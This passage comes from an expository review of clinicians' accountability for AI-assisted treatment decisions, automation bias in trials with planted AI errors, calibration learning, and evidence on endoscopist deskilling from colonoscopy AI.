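Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, a senior author of the Boston study, argue that clinicians must take responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They argue that treatment choices, unlike diagnoses, aren't simply right or wrong, because they depend on which risks a particular patient should accept. Trials often exclude people with several illnesses or unusual circumstances, so good care sometimes means departing from the standard answer, and someone must be accountable for doing so. They think a clinician who will be held responsible, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

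The Boston results give this some support, because clinicians' plans were better than AMIE's on practicality and cost. The AMA, the main US doctors' association, takes a similar position in its framework on physicians and AI, which holds physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals.

By contrast, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* concludes that AI alone may come to provide better care than physicians who use AI, at least in some areas, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). Advisory Board (2026) reports that the essay also argues that keeping people involved can make performance worse. The g-AMIE edits that spoiled a diagnosis fit that argument, but the edits that improved follow-up do not. A single comparison between AI alone and AI with a physician would average these harms and benefits.

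Parsons and Rodman's argument also has a difficulty, because responsibility doesn't make a check effective. Vedadi and colleagues told their reviewers to act as though they were responsible for what happened to the patient, and raters still found half of the reviewers' decisions inappropriate. No actual patient could suffer or sue, so real responsibility might have made the reviewers more careful. But it can't supply a physical examination or an answer to a question the AI never asked, and a tired reviewer may still fall into automation bias.

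Parsons and Rodman partly anticipate this by saying that a clinician really owns a decision only if they still reason about it. By that standard, a physician who approves a queue of messages without time to read the transcripts does not own those decisions in any useful sense, even if a court would hold them liable. Having a named physician would still be of some value to injured patients, who could complain or seek compensation, but it does little to prevent injuries.

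A health service that relies on sign-off could measure whether its reviewers can reason about each case. It could slip test cases with known errors into the queue, record how often reviewers catch the errors and how long they spend reviewing, and see whether the catch rate falls as the queue grows. It could then base the number of cases per reviewer on those results rather than on the time the AI is supposed to save.

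## Do clinicians get better at working with AI over time, or do they lose skill?

Most of the experiments described so far tested clinicians over a few sessions with an unfamiliar AI. After months of use, clinicians might make better decisions because they have had training in how AI fails or have seen this particular system's mistakes. They might also make worse decisions because the AI now does the work that used to keep them in practice. A radiologist could get better at judging an AI's advice and, at the same time, get worse at reading scans without it.

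### Teaching physicians about AI

Physicians who have had training in AI can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

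Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
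|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Only half of the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large as the table shows. But some of the gap may reflect help from correct advice, because nobody in the trial worked without AI.

The trial also doesn't show that the course was useless. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group, and that untrained physicians might have done even worse.

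A later trial gave trained physicians a warning while they were deciding. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

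This is one of the few remedies supported by randomised evidence, but the benefit came from information on the screen, and physicians may not do any better once it is gone. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to catch. When a language model makes a mistake on its own, other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green despite the error.

### Learning what a confidence score means

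People can learn from experience how far to trust an AI's confidence score, even a badly calibrated one. For *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) recruited 200 people through an online panel. They did not select for clinicians, and probably few or none of the participants were.

Each participant saw coloured dots for one second, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. There were actually equal numbers of each colour, so participants could do well over the 50 rounds only by working out what the confidence score meant. The AI was right half the time. Li and Steyvers gave different groups an AI whose confidence scores were reasonable, too high, too low, or reversed (high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong).

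| AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a short formula. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability:

log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

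Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight they give to its confidence score. After each round, the person compares what they expected with what happened and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the difference.

On average, participants started with *b* at about 0.6 and *w* at about 0.7, which means they believed that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right 65% of the time, and that one reporting 80% was right 83% of the time. If the AI reports 80% and is wrong, *b* falls to about 0.2 at the learning rate estimated for the group whose AI was overconfident. The person then believes that an AI reporting 50% is right only 55% of the time, so a single confident mistake removes most of the excess trust.

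Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants who saw them were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The reversed-score group started out assuming that high confidence was a good sign. By the end they mostly ignored the score, but they had not learned that high confidence was a bad sign. Clinicians who start out believing that a deferral means "condition absent" might find it similarly hard to learn that the condition is often present, though nobody seems to have tested this.

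Immediate feedback doesn't always work. In an experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the participants, mostly nurses, received it and still accepted wrong advice. They saw only 21 cases and were judging medical advice, whereas the dots experiment included a score that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. People probably need a visible pattern in the errors before feedback can teach them much.

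### Why clinicians seldom get this feedback

Each adjustment in the formula depends on finding out whether the AI was right. In clinical work that information is usually late or missing, which Li and Steyvers expect to make learning harder.

The feedback is also lopsided, so radiologists can learn a good deal about the AI's false alarms but very little about its misses. If an AI marks a mammogram as suspicious and the radiologist recalls the woman, further tests show within weeks whether she has cancer. If the AI marks nothing and the radiologist agrees, nobody does a biopsy, and a missed cancer may take two or three years to appear. By then the radiologist may not hear about the cancer or remember the scan.

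Even when clinicians find out how every case turned out, an accurate AI gives them few mistakes to learn from. Participants in the dots experiment saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds, but an AI that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three errors in 50 cases. In the NHS chest X-ray trial described earlier, a clinician would have had to follow up about 400 X-rays that the AI had classed as normal to find one significant miss.

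Clinicians may not notice that a system performs poorly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* observes that they see sepsis alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge calibration across a whole hospital. What they learn can also go out of date, since a new scanner or a software update can change what a given score means.

Deferred cases are also harder to learn from, because the AI gives no answer that could turn out right or wrong. Clinicians would benefit instead from knowing how often the condition is present in deferred cases, but a clinician who sees a few deferrals a week would need the hospital to collect and report those outcomes.

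### Colonoscopy on days without AI

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

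In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

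The study was observational and looked back at existing records, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795. Endoscopists may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, and they had no data on how long each examination took.

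Colonoscopies done with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% from before, although that difference could be due to chance. Lost skill doesn't easily explain the lower rate, because the AI was there to point out what the endoscopist might miss. Busier clinics or lower-risk patients would reduce detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the endoscopists in them had become worse at working without it.

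Even if the AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may have searched less carefully when it was off rather than lost skill. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that clinicians who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, though there were too few to be sure.

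### Later studies found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?* identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence on skill loss, but at least two other studies have measured it and found no decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger.

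| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with the AI. After they stopped using it, their detection rate was not clearly higher than before they started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. So there is no good evidence that they learned anything lasting from it.

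Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom was also an author of the Polish study, suggest that the harm in Poland was temporary. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it altogether. That may be right, but the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For experienced endoscopists, it is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The measure also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in finding smaller ones.

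A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation because colonoscopies were done with and without AI during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a single hospital that had installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients over three years, detection without AI didn't decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the system's developers were on the study team. Endoscopists may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

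A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises another worry, that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. Endoscopists in the rooms without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. But the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, and a gap that large in cancers could also mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, which would make the adenoma comparison less reliable too.

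Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result did alone. A smaller or temporary loss of attention remains quite possible. Most hospitals wouldn't notice either kind of loss, because they measure performance with the AI switched on. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at sites that received AI and fell slightly elsewhere. The increase is good for patients, but it doesn't show how the same endoscopists would do without AI. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide trainees' weaknesses until they have to work without it.

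### Less practice, harder cases

Some health leaders think certain lost skills will stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth in Ohio. He used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He said that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications.

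This argument is hard to apply to deferral. A system that defers hands over the cases it is least able to handle, and the clinician has to manage them without its help. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the AI kept 800 and passed on 200. A radiologist in that department would lose four-fifths of their routine reading, including most of the normal scans from which people learn what normal looks like. The benefit of deferring disappeared if clinicians' accuracy on the 200 scans fell from 80% to 70%.

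Radiologists could also gain skill, since specialists who see mostly difficult cases often become very good at them. A department could use the time it saves to bring in difficult scans from other hospitals, which would give its radiologists more practice. If it cuts total radiologist hours instead, each radiologist will see more difficult cases only if the remaining cases go to fewer people.

Developers tune the deferral rule on past decisions by clinicians who were reading every case. If those clinicians later become less accurate, the rule will overestimate their accuracy and keep sending them cases that the AI would now handle better. The hospital can't easily detect the decline on cases the AI handles alone, because clinicians no longer read them.

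### Keeping clinicians in practice

Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, said in June 2026 that deskilling had no established solution (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Several remedies are plausible, but no clinical trial appears to have tested whether any of them preserves unaided skill.

The most obvious safeguard is regular work without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes auditing clinicians' unaided performance, but says the idea still needs testing. The colonoscopy studies give mixed, indirect evidence. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. The Japanese hospital kept AI out of half its rooms, and detection did not fall. Days without AI may therefore not protect skills by themselves, particularly if nothing else changes and clinicians just treat them as days without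 a safety net.

Unaided readings would still be useful for measurement. In the example of 1,000 scans, a department could also send a random 5% of the AI's 800 scans to a radiologist, adding 40 readings to the 200 that radiologists already do. The extra readings would show how accurate radiologists still are on ordinary scans, provide current data for the deferral rule, and catch some of the AI's mistakes.

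Planting test cases with known answers could give clinicians feedback they otherwise lack. Researchers have added mammograms showing cancer to radiologists' ordinary workload to measure how many they miss, but it seems they haven't tested whether this keeps radiologists alert to an AI's errors. Detecting a decline would also take many planted cases. If a radiologist finds 14 of 20 planted cancers, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so a hospital would have to pool results from many radiologists or several years.

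A hospital could also run practice sessions with old cases. To show clinicians 25 errors by an AI that is 95% accurate, the hospital would need about 500 cases, or a smaller set with extra errors added. Extra errors save time but could teach clinicians to distrust a good system, so the instructor should tell them the AI's true error rate.

For trainees, how the AI helps may matter more than how often. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students, described in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026). Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did much better than the control group during practice, but scored 17% worse in an exam without it. Those whose AI tutor prompted them to work through the problem did even better in practice, and no worse than the control group in the exam. An endoscopy system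 could similarly wait until the trainee has searched each section of the bowel before marking what it has detected. A trial could then compare trainees' detection rates with the AI switched off.
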